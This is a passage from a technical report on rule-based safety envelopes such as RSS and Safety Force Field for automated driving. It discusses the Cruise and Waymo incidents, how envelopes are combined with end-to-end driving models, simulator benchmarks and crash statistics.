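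| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it; the car is travelling at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
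| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to move the car out of traffic. Remote operators connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. The car stopped early only because the software detected a slipping wheel, and it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

A rule envelope would not have changed the approach much. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. From the reported speeds, the car was still at least 17 metres from the crosswalk when she left its lane. With the parameters of the worked example, it would have needed about 10 metres to respond and stop, so RSS would have allowed the acceleration. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with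 California law, which requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

RSS and SFF would also not have reacted to the danger next to the car, because they check the ego vehicle against each road user in turn and do not check whether two other road users are about to hit each other. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise software had predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

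Exponent found that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. If the danger began at that moment, RSS with a half-second response time would have required braking to start 0.28 seconds before impact, only 0.03 seconds before the car actually sent its brake command. Shortening the response time would have made more difference than adding the rule.

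RSS forbids a stopped car from setting off when someone is too close in front of it, and SFF would reject a command that pushed the car's claimed set further into a person's. Either rule would have stopped the car from restarting to pull over if the software had still listed the pedestrian as an obstacle, but it had lost track of her. The car's body hid her from the lidar. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them. A safety envelope that relied on the same object list would have approved the manoeuvre.

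Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a defect that, in the company's words as quoted by NHTSA, could make a car "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary". Koopman recommends that, after hitting something, a car wait briefly for a remote operator and not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. The rule is sensible and does not depend on the software having kept track of the person.

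Staying stopped can also be wrong. In November 2025, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and stayed there, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

Koopman suspects that Cruise's car was so quick to pull over because robotaxis that stalled and blocked traffic had brought the company intense criticism.

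### Stalled fleets and emergency vehicles

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state's regulator that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm, so some cars stayed stopped at junctions until an operator replied. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

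Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis must be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

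Each car that waited for confirmation was being cautious, but many cars waiting at once for the same reason caused harm that a guarantee about one car does not cover. Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free them in a particular order. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of them.

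In July 2026, the head of the US road-safety regulator wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. NHTSA (2026) rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system falls short even when nothing is broken. Texas now requires operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). That is a long delay for an ambulance, so the rule addresses only the worst cases.

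### Harms without a collision

A car can also keep every safe distance and still drive dangerously. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may cross the road in front of it. If the car leaves 2 metres of clearance as it passes the bus, the 2017 RSS formula for hidden pedestrians would allow a speed of about 10 km/h. SFF also assumes hidden road users where they could reasonably be, but neither model includes the legal duty to stop.

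Texas officials counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses in the school year up to the company's recall in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said its cars would stop or begin to stop, then drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

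It happened again in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the recall. NTSB investigators found that the car had stopped correctly and had asked a remote operator in Michigan whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The operator answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash.

Other recalls in 2026 concerned places rather than road users:

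- Waymo's software might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).
- Waymo cars could enter a closed motorway construction zone, a fault that affected up to 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026).
- Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its whole fleet after a car drove into a smoke-covered fire scene, as Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, describes.

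### When the layers disagree

NVIDIA's researchers would reply that such duties belong in other layers. This works well for school buses because a traffic-law layer can command a stop, which the envelope always allows.

Safety layers can conflict when one of them requires the car to move. For example, an ambulance may be stuck behind the ego vehicle in a narrow street and can pass only if the car pulls over to within 40 centimetres of a person standing at the kerb. With the pedestrian parameters given earlier, RSS requires about 50 centimetres, so the envelope blocks the manoeuvre and the ambulance waits. A human driver would probably make eye contact with the person and move forward slowly.

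Designers could let the car accept smaller margins when it hears a siren, but a false detection would then weaken the collision check, a dependency NVIDIA set out to avoid. A rulebook could rank the two duties in advance, but either order would sometimes be wrong. Remote operators can judge each case, but the operator in Austin gave the wrong answer and the operators in San Francisco could not keep up.

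Some conflicts are avoidable if the car acts earlier. A rule could forbid it from entering a railway crossing unless there is room on the far side, so that it never has to stop on the tracks. Goal-aware RSS, which derives the conditions for reaching a particular stopping place, could express this rule. But another driver might take the space after the car has started to cross, so a safety proof would need a further assumption about other drivers. If that assumption failed, one rule would require the car to clear the tracks and another would require it to brake for the vehicle in front. RSS avoids this kind of contradiction by never requiring a car to speed up.

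## Combining a rule envelope with an end-to-end driving model

Engineers can fix a conventional planner by rewriting the code that made a bad decision. A neural network trained to drive has no such code, so explicit rules have to act on its output, the process that generates the output, or its training.

The choice determines how much of the safety proof still holds. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a truck has stopped in its lane 60 metres ahead. The end-to-end model treats the truck as pulling away and proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for the next three seconds. The proposed path ends 6 metres short of the truck, at 21 metres per second, so a checker that looked only for overlaps would approve it. But from there the vehicle would need about 28 metres to stop, even braking at 8 metres per second squared.

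### Correcting the command

An envelope can leave the model's plan unchecked and test only the command about to reach the throttle and brakes. With RSS and the parameters of the worked example, the gap to the truck becomes too short after 0.7 seconds, when the truck is 49 metres away. The envelope then overrides the throttle command and brakes the car at 4 metres per second squared. The car stops about 15 metres behind the truck if braking starts at once, and about 2.5 metres behind it if the software takes the full half-second response time. SFF, without a reaction delay, would let the car accelerate for 1.3 seconds and then stop it just behind the truck.

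This arrangement keeps the whole conditional guarantee, because the proofs of RSS and SFF do not depend on how the planner works. The envelope still needs the truck's position as input.

The drawback is that the model must plan its next move from a position it did not choose. Guan and colleagues describe a familiar weakness of models that learn by imitating people, whose errors compound once the car leaves the situations that human drivers produce. Few human drivers accelerate towards a stopped truck and then brake firmly 49 metres from it, so the training data will contain few examples of what to do next.

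### Rejecting the path and calling a fallback

A checker can also examine the whole three-second path before the car follows any of it. If it requires a safe RSS distance at every moment, it rejects the path while the truck is still 60 metres away and hands control to a fallback. This is the Simplex arrangement, with a neural network as the untrusted controller.

The simplest fallback, firm braking in lane, stops the car after 28 metres. This leaves it 32 metres behind the truck, which will confuse the driver behind the car. A second complete planner could brake more gently, at about 2 metres per second squared, and stop 5 metres from the truck, but the carmaker would have to build and maintain two driving systems.

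The safety proof still holds if the fallback has already passed the check and is always available, as in online verification, where the car keeps its last verified escape maneuver in memory. It fails if the software calls the fallback planner only after rejecting the first planner's path and the fallback planner has no safe path either.

Designers also need a rule for returning control to the model. If the model regains control as soon as one of its paths passes the rule check, the car may repeatedly brake for half a second and accelerate again as it approaches a truck. A minimum waiting time prevents this but leaves the more limited fallback controller in control for longer.

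### Choosing among several paths

Many newer models produce several possible paths and score each one. Guan and colleagues list VADv2 and DiffusionDrive as examples. Rules can remove the paths that break a condition, so that the car follows the highest-scoring path that remains.

Suppose the model gives accelerating a score of 55%, holding speed 30%, and braking at 2 metres per second squared 15%. Holding speed would leave the car 15 metres from the truck at 15 metres per second, where RSS requires 42 metres, so the rules remove both that option and accelerating. Braking would leave it 24 metres away at 9 metres per second, where RSS requires 19 metres, so that option remains. The car slows gently from the start on a path the model generated, without an abrupt handover to another controller.

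The proof holds only if at least one path always passes the rule check, which a network cannot guarantee. If the network failed to detect the truck, none of its proposed paths will stop for it. Designers can ensure that a path passes by adding a verified stop to the list, or use a rulebook to rank the violations when no path complies.

### Guiding the model and shaping its training

If a model builds its path in stages, software can correct the path before it is finished. Diffusion models, for example, start from random noise and refine it step by step into a path. At each step, the software can calculate how badly the unfinished path breaks a rule and adjust it to reduce the violation.

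The push has to compete with what the model learned. In the truck scene, the gentlest steady braking that keeps the RSS distance for all three seconds is about 1.6 metres per second squared. If *u* is the acceleration, a simple version of guidance minimises

(u − 2)² + w(u + 1.6)²

where the first term pulls towards the model's proposal, the second towards the rule, and *w* sets the strength of the rule. The result is

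u = (2 − 1.6w)/(1 + w)

With *w* at 1, the car still accelerates slightly, at 0.2 metres per second squared. With *w* at 9 it brakes at 1.2, and with *w* at 99 at 1.56. No finite weight makes it brake at 1.6. Guidance produces smoother and more natural paths than a late override, but it provides no guarantee unless a hard check follows.

Training a model to follow the rules is even further from the safety proof. Engineers can penalise the model in simulation whenever it breaks a rule. Penalties for falling short of RSS distances are more useful here than penalties for crashes. A competent model crashes too rarely to learn much from it, as a 2016 Mobileye paper showed, but it falls short of the distances much more often. In the truck scene, the model would incur a penalty from 0.7 seconds onwards, even if the truck then pulled away without a collision. The simulator also has the truck's exact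 position, so training can teach the model to brake for trucks that an envelope's own detector would miss.

The model learns a tendency to avoid collisions, which may not extend to a truck that looks unlike any in the training data. If the model is trained with its safety filter switched on and the filter prevents every crash, the model is never penalised for driving at trucks and can learn to rely on the filter to brake. Penalising each intervention by the filter avoids this.

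### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software uses an end-to-end system for the core driving. A classical system, built on NVIDIA's Halos safety system, runs in parallel to provide redundancy and guardrails. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this software with a human driver supervising, which NVIDIA calls Level 2++. The next S-Class combines the same two kinds of system in a design that NVIDIA calls ready for Level 4, at which no driver needs to supervise.

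The end-to-end side uses Alpamayo, a family of models that take in video, reason in words about the scene and produce a driving action. The first open version has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), and NVIDIA (2026) expects developers to fine-tune it or distil it by training another model to imitate it. Guan and colleagues count the link between language and action among the field's open problems. Reasoning in words does not make the path safe, because a model could write "stopped truck ahead" and still output an accelerating path, so an envelope has to check the path itself.

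What NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls a policy and safety evaluator chooses between the two systems. NVIDIA has given different impressions of how it chooses. In Stellar Moments' *Jensen Huang's CES 2026 Keynote* (2026), a third-party summary of Huang's January speech, the evaluator gives control to Alpamayo when confidence is high and to the classical system when it is low. According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Sarah Tariq, who runs NVIDIA's driving software, described the car as picking the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's.

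These would be very different safety mechanisms. If the evaluator compares the two paths and the classical one brakes for the truck, the car brakes. If it goes by confidence, a model that is confidently wrong keeps control and accelerates. Both accounts could be true if confidence is one input to the comparison, but NVIDIA has not published the switching logic, and it has described the share of driving time that each system handles only as "usually".

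Other protections remain if the evaluator chooses badly. In June 2026 NVIDIA described Halos Applications, a layer of "deterministic, rule-based functions" that includes automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and collision warning. Of these, only emergency braking would stop the car in the truck scene. If it triggered at a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, it would act after 1.9 seconds, when the car was 28 metres from the truck and travelling at nearly 19 metres per second. Full braking at 8 metres per second squared would then take 22 metres, leaving little room for delay. Both RSS and SFF would intervene much earlier.

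In S&P Global Mobility's *Q&A with NVIDIA*, NVIDIA's head of automotive, Ali Kani, also mentions tens of thousands of monitors, which Kani compares to the error-checking in computer memory. The monitors make the car ignore corrupted results, so they would not catch a bad decision that the network computed correctly.

The two systems are only partly separate. NVIDIA gives the classical system its own safety-certified perception and planning, which should help when the end-to-end model misses something. But RoboHorizon reports that both systems run on a single chip, in a car without lidar, so a chip fault or weather that blinds the cameras could affect both.

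### What became of the Safety Force Field

NVIDIA's recent safety documents do not mention SFF. The company's March 2025 safety report recommends guardrails for generative AI and lists its work on IEEE 2846, the standard on assumptions about other road users. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a current overview of Halos, pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks" but does not specify them. SFF may still be running inside the classical system, since NVIDIA's developer documentation describes it in detail, but the company has not confirmed this.

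*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, uses formal reachability analysis to define "Safety Zones", which identify the obstacles that matter to a given driving task. The software applies these zones to the results of simulated drives to find failures, and does not use them there to veto commands.

The evidence they want is mostly statistical. For turns and crossings at unprotected junctions, one illustrative target allows one conflict that drivers could not generally control per 20,000 hours of supervised driving. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers need about three times as many hours, 60,000, without such a conflict. Topan and colleagues consider the older methods of functional safety, which suit predictable software, necessary but no longer sufficient for AI-based systems.

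When NVIDIA launched Halos, Marco Pavone, who leads the company's research on automated vehicles, said that systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Engineers cannot verify a system part by part if it has no separate parts. This is an argument for a separate rule envelope, which engineers can verify by itself.

### Mobileye's compound AI

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system of specialised models for sensing, planning and acting, with fixed logic where the company considers it most important. That logic still includes RSS because it covers safety principles that "don't need to be learned".

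Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, explain this combination using two sources of error from statistics. Bias is error from simplifications built into a system, such as reducing a street to a list of objects, and variance is error from learning with limited examples. An end-to-end model has fewer simplifications but needs far more data, while a fixed rule adds some bias but removes variance. They compare this to ChatGPT, which multiplies 3,456 by 3,678 by writing a short program instead of learning long multiplication from examples. The stopping distance to a truck can likewise be calculated instead of learned.

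Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also doubt that data alone can remove the last rare failures. In their thought experiment, a million cars each drive an hour a day, and the driving model fails in 1,000 different rare situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours. The fleet then has one failure a day, or one per million hours. Reaching Mobileye's target of 10 million hours between failures would require finding and fixing 900 of the situations, which they estimate would take about three years.

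Their estimate is too low under their own assumptions. As engineers fix situations, the remaining ones turn up less often, and once half are left, the fleet meets one only every two days. The waiting times add up to about 2,300 days, or more than six years. As they say, the real distribution could be more or less favorable than this. An engineered system also has rare failures of its own.

In addition to a target failure rate, Mobileye's 2024 safety methodology requires the absence of unreasonable risk, and RSS matters most for this requirement. A car that accelerated toward a stopped truck once in 20 million hours would meet the failure-rate target, but an RSS envelope working from correct perception would never allow it. For perception errors, Mobileye relies on redundant sensing and combination methods such as Primary–Guardian–Fallback.

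In January 2026 Shashua announced a further layer above the planner. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes how the company divides the work. "Fast Think" handles steering and braking dozens of times a second and is responsible for immediate safety. "Slow Think" interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer blocking a lane and waving cars round. It changes the planner's priorities, for example by making the car yield more readily or stop overtaking, but issues no steering or braking commands.

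Mobileye says the slow layer is not safety-critical, so it need not meet the same hardware requirements and could even run in the cloud. This is true of collisions with detected road users, because RSS limits every command regardless of what the slow layer recommends. In the truck scene, bad advice from the slow layer could lead the planner to try to proceed too soon, but RSS would still make the car brake.

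It is less convincing for harms that no distance rule covers. RSS does not stop a car from passing a school bus with its lights flashing, or from driving into floodwater. If the slow layer is the only one that can recognise such a scene, a mistake or a lost connection there could hurt somebody. Mobileye would then need a fast, dependable rule for each known hazard of this kind, leaving the slow layer to handle the cases nobody had foreseen.

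### GM's guardrails

General Motors also calls its design compound AI. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), by GM's director of onboard autonomy, describes a shared network that processes the sensor data and feeds two other parts, one that generates the path and one that decodes objects and maps in a form people can read. Guardrails for physics, drivable space and safety margins then act directly on the path.

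GM also applies explicit rules in training, rewarding the model for progress and safety and penalizing it for collisions and crossing boundaries. A model that has learned to stay within a limit should propose fewer paths that the guardrails have to change.

Agarwal argues that guardrails alone improve the safety of an end-to-end model, which still needs a great deal of data and is hard to inspect and validate. GM's answer is the readable list of objects. If a test car accelerated towards a truck, engineers could see whether the truck was missing from the list or the guardrails had failed to respond to it.

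The list is less useful as an independent check because it comes from the same early network layers as the path. Agarwal does not describe a separate perception channel for the guardrails, the numerical margins they enforce, or what the car does when they reject a path.

### Systems that lean on learning

Tesla, the best-known example, presented its driver-assistance software as a network that runs from "photons" to driving controls, without hand-written code to join separate modules. Such a design can still contain rules, but they enter through the training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz recount Elon Musk's example of Tesla having to remove recordings of drivers who roll through stop signs so that the network would not copy them. To teach a rule about stopped trucks, engineers would similarly choose recordings of people who brake in good time. This approach does not prevent Tesla from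 also running checks in the car.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that an end-to-end model only moves the hand-written code from the car to the preparation of data, where bugs are harder to find. They also point out that Tesla's cars display the surrounding vehicles, and suspect that the network learns to detect objects because this reduces the data it needs. Their company competes with Tesla, and they are inferring how its network works.

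The British company Wayve also relies on a single learned driving model, an approach NVIDIA calls AV 2.0. Kani names Wayve among the companies writing software for Hyperion, NVIDIA's standard set of vehicle computers and sensors. Potter explains in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that carmakers can pair Hyperion with NVIDIA's driving software or their own. A learned driving model from one company could therefore run above safety functions from another. Separate development would make shared mistakes less likely, but the two would be harder to tune to work together.

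Waymo uses a learned model to generate paths and a validation layer in the car to check them. This design is closest to the pattern of rejecting a path. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite Waymo as proof that an engineered system can be good enough for a safe driverless car, and wrote in 2024 that there was no such precedent for relying on data alone.

### Whether rules help a better driver

The argument that an end-to-end model needs rules beneath it rests on rare events. Nobody can show by test driving that a network will never accelerate towards a stopped truck, but engineers can show that an envelope that detects the truck will stop the car. NVIDIA adds that regulators want evidence of bounded behaviour as well as good performance. Copying human drivers is also an imperfect approach, since many follow too closely.

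One argument against letting the envelope override the network is that its rules use a simplified picture of the road. The network may have detected that a stopped truck's brake lights have gone off and the queue ahead of it is moving, while the envelope represents the truck only as a stationary object 60 metres away. If the envelope then brakes, it may override a better decision, and an unnecessary stop can cause a rear-end collision.

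Whether a rule envelope makes an end-to-end driving model safer depends on how good the model already is. Suppose the model alone would cause one serious crash every 100,000 hours, and the envelope prevents 90% of these, or nine per million hours. If the envelope also brakes needlessly once every 1,000 hours, it does so 1,000 times per million hours. It then does more harm than good if more than about one in 110 of these stops causes an equally serious crash. If the model improves tenfold, the envelope prevents only 0.9 crashes per million hours, and the limit tightens to about one in 1,100. An unchanged envelope could therefore start to do more harm than good as the model improves.

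Designers can loosen the envelope as the model improves, so that it acts only when the physical limit is close, but then the proof covers fewer of the things other drivers might do. Alternatively, they can make the envelope more accurate. Topan and colleagues give one needless high-speed emergency stop in 10,000 hours as an example target. At that rate, the limit for the improved driver returns to about one in 110.

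The argument therefore depends on how often the envelope intervenes, how often its interventions are correct, and what happens to traffic behind the car when they are wrong. NVIDIA, Mobileye and GM publish none of these figures for the systems described here.

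## Evidence from simulation and from driven miles

Without intervention figures from carmakers, the public evidence comes mainly from simulations and crash records. Some researchers attach rule-based guards to open driving models in simulators and count the crashes with and without the guards. Others compare the crash records of driverless fleets with those of human drivers.

### A guard on a frozen driving model

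*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest simulator test. The researchers left the network of TransFuser v6, a leading end-to-end driving model that uses cameras, lidar and radar, unchanged. They added a guard that corrects the command just before it reaches the vehicle.

The command consists of two numbers between −1 and 1. One runs from full braking to full throttle, and the other sets the steering. At every step, five rules each put a limit on one of these numbers:

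- The collision rule brakes for obstacles on the planned path, with a stopping distance taken from RSS.
- The speed rule keeps the car within the urban limit.
- The red-light rule brings the car to a stop at the line.
- The pedestrian rule makes the car yield early to anyone in the crossing ahead or about to enter it.
- The steering rule narrows the steering range as speed rises, so that the tyres keep their grip.

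The guard then sends the permitted command closest to the model's. Because each rule limits a single number, the guard only has to cut back any number that exceeds its limit. If the model's command is 60% throttle and the strictest rule requires at least 20% braking, the car brakes at 20% and steers as the model proposed.

For a hazard such as a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop. At 20 metres from the hazard, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, that speed is 12.6 metres per second. The guard brakes in proportion to the car's excess over that speed. If an excess of 5 metres per second triggered full braking, a car travelling at 13 metres per second would at first brake at about 7% of full force, although stopping in time requires 4.2 metres per second squared. The braking increases as the car gets closer. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues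 call the corrections "safe by construction", but they do not prove a theorem like those for RSS and SFF.

The collision rule considers only obstacles within a corridor around the planned path, so parked cars at the kerb do not trigger it. The corridor narrows when the model is already steering around something. The required distance omits the RSS assumption that the ego vehicle accelerates while it responds, which shortens it by ten metres in the worked example. The guard is stricter than RSS for oncoming traffic. If two cars approach each other at 10 metres per second, the guard requires 60 metres, while RSS requires 44 with the same braking and delay.

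The guard gets most of its information from the driving model, but it also treats any solid object on the radar as an obstacle. In one test, the model mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it. The radar detected the wall, and the guard intervened.

### Fewer collisions and more waiting

The main benchmark, Fail2Drive, runs in the CARLA simulator and has 100 pairs of routes averaging about 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road. One uses objects and layouts like those in training, and the other changes their appearance and arrangement. The protocol runs every route three times.

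| Measure | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed successfully (%) | 93.3 | 92.3 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The guard helped in unfamiliar scenes. Over 300 runs with the guard and 300 without it, collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The drop in vehicle collisions, from 14 to 10, could easily be chance, but the rise in successful runs, from 212 to 244, is too large to be chance.

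The car also drove more slowly. The share of routes with a minimum-speed infraction rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score deducts points for both collisions and slow progress, so the gain from fewer collisions and the loss from slower driving nearly cancelled out. The success rate evidently does not count minimum-speed infractions, since 92% of routes had one and 81% still succeeded.

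Patiño Idarraga and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. This is reasonable when a car waits at an empty crossing, but a stop on a railway line or in a fast lane can itself cause a crash. A better benchmark would count a stop as harmless only if it forced nobody else to brake hard or swerve.

In one of their examples, the model planned a path into the oncoming lane, the rules allowed no way forward, and the guard stopped the car until the run timed out. The guard cannot propose a better path. The frozen model kept its plan, and the design has no mechanism to make it choose another.

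On Bench2Drive, a second CARLA benchmark whose scenes the model handles well, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%, which is about five times as many failures. If a car met a mixture of these scenes and the unfamiliar ones from Fail2Drive, the guard would raise the overall success rate only if the unfamiliar scenes made up more than about 28% of the mixture. It may improve safety at a much lower share, because many of the added failures are probably delays, but the published totals do not separate delays from collisions.

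The size of the effect is also uncertain. The scores without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so any difference between that set-up and the researchers' own counts as an effect of the guard. The researchers also tested the five rules only as a set, so the improvement may come partly from the RSS distance and partly from the car driving more slowly.

### Safety guidance inside the model

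In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) changed the DiffusionDrive model itself, adding training penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving jerkily. During driving, the software also makes small variations of the model's preferred path, adds the model's second and third choices, and picks the safest according to a map and the predicted movements of other road users.

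DriveSafer was tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses 12,146 scenes from real driving. The model proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the benchmark scores it without letting other road users react. A path scores zero if it hits a moving road user, leaves the road or goes the wrong way. DriveSafer cut the number of zero scores from 653 to 340, a 48% reduction.

Almost all of the improvement came from keeping the car on the road. Zero scores for leaving the road fell from 448 to 154, while all other zero scores fell only from 205 to 186. The no-collision score barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3 out of 100. The software can find the edge of the road on a map, but avoiding a collision also depends on predicting what other people will do.

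*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) did better on collisions without an outside guard. Its network predicts how the scene would develop for each candidate path and estimates the chance of contact with every road user at every time step. It collided in 61 of the 12,146 scenes, a no-collision score of 99.5. But a good score for a few seconds of planning is weak evidence of how well a system handles a whole drive. On Bench2Drive, where the car's earlier choices affect what it faces later, SafeDrive's driving score was 66.8, compared with 94.5 for TransFuser v6 without a guard.

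Language models that drive need a different kind of correction because they choose actions in words. *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked these choices against traffic rules written in logic, but measured how well the system predicted the right action, not how often it crashed. *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) also tracks how the scene develops over several steps. When a choice breaks a rule, the software sends the model an explanation of the rule and prompts it to choose again. In a closed-loop CARLA test, this raised route success from 8.46% to 12.32%, a relative gain of 46%, though the guarded model still failed on nearly 88% of routes.

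In a separate test on accident scenes, another language model judged the driving model's answers. For the driving model DriveLM, asking again reduced the judged accident rate from 64% to 36% and raised the score for completing the driving task. Forcing a cautious action such as a stop reduced the judged accident rate further, to 29%, but lowered the task score.

GuardAD is also slow. On a server with eight data-centre graphics processors, DriveLM took an average of 1.77 seconds per decision with the guard and 1.36 seconds without it. A car at 15 metres per second travels about 27 metres in 1.77 seconds. The model also makes the final decision, so its output can still break the rule, whereas the guard on TransFuser v6 changes the command directly.

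### From the simulator to the road

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the planner. Even if a simulator reproduces one planner's real crash rate almost perfectly, a second planner might have an odd habit that confuses human drivers and occasionally causes a crash. If the first planner lacked that habit, the match in crash rates doesn't test whether the simulator models people's reactions to it.

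A guard makes the car stop at moments when the unguarded model would have driven on, so the simulator has to predict how people behind the car respond. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did not measure ride comfort, so their results do not show how abrupt the stops were.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a "physical-world" test of GuardAD, but it took place in a laboratory. A person drove a vehicle simulator through a scene in which a pedestrian ran into the road. The researchers then gave the recordings to the models and checked whether the models would have stopped in time. Out of 20 trials each, the human crashed in 7 (35%), DriveLM in 13 (65%) and DriveLM with the guard in 8 (40%), one more than the human.

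Track tests reveal problems that simulations miss, such as the brake lag on the truck with the barrier filter. Pek and Althoff's 127 experiments with a BMW tested online verification with real sensors and brakes. The Shanghai study described earlier applied RSS to recordings of human drivers, so no real car had to carry out the resulting commands.

Track tests are too few to measure how often an envelope fails. Even if a car passed 127 tests without a collision, its true failure rate in such tests could, at 95% confidence, be as high as 2.3%.

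### The mileage lemma

Mobileye's case for a formal model rests partly on the same statistics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human fatality rate at one per million hours of driving and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, at 10⁻⁹ per hour. They took this target partly from aviation, where they say it is the probability that a wing comes off in mid-air.

Their lemma concerns a car that crashes with probability *p* in each hour and drives for 1/*p* hours. The probability of no crash at all is

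(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e⁻² ≈ 0.135

which follows from the inequality 1 − x ≥ e^(−2x) for small *x*. For very small *p* the true value is about 0.37. So a car whose fatality rate is 10⁻⁸, ten times the target, has a better than one in three chance of driving 100 million hours without a death. Its record would then look the same as that of a car that never kills anyone.

Driving longer solves this. If deaths occur at a rate of *p* per hour, the chance of driving 3/*p* hours without one is about 5%, so three billion hours without a death would show a rate below 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence. But at 30 miles per hour, this is 90 billion miles, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that any change to the planning software restarts the count.

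The argument is sound for the chosen target but depends heavily on it. Showing that a car is merely as safe as a human, by the paper's figure, would take three million hours, or 90 million miles, without a death. Less severe crashes are common enough to allow a comparison much sooner.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At 30 miles per hour, that is about nine million hours. Even if nobody had died in a crash, the record would show only that the fatality rate was below about one per three million hours, a limit roughly 330 times the Mobileye target. Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately.

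The differences are large for less rare events. The table compares automated vehicles' crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. That count is small, but even if the true average were nine, about the highest that fits the data, the reduction would be 85%.

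Human drivers do not report every crash, so when Waymo compares its cars with them, it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also weights the human crash figures by where its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes.

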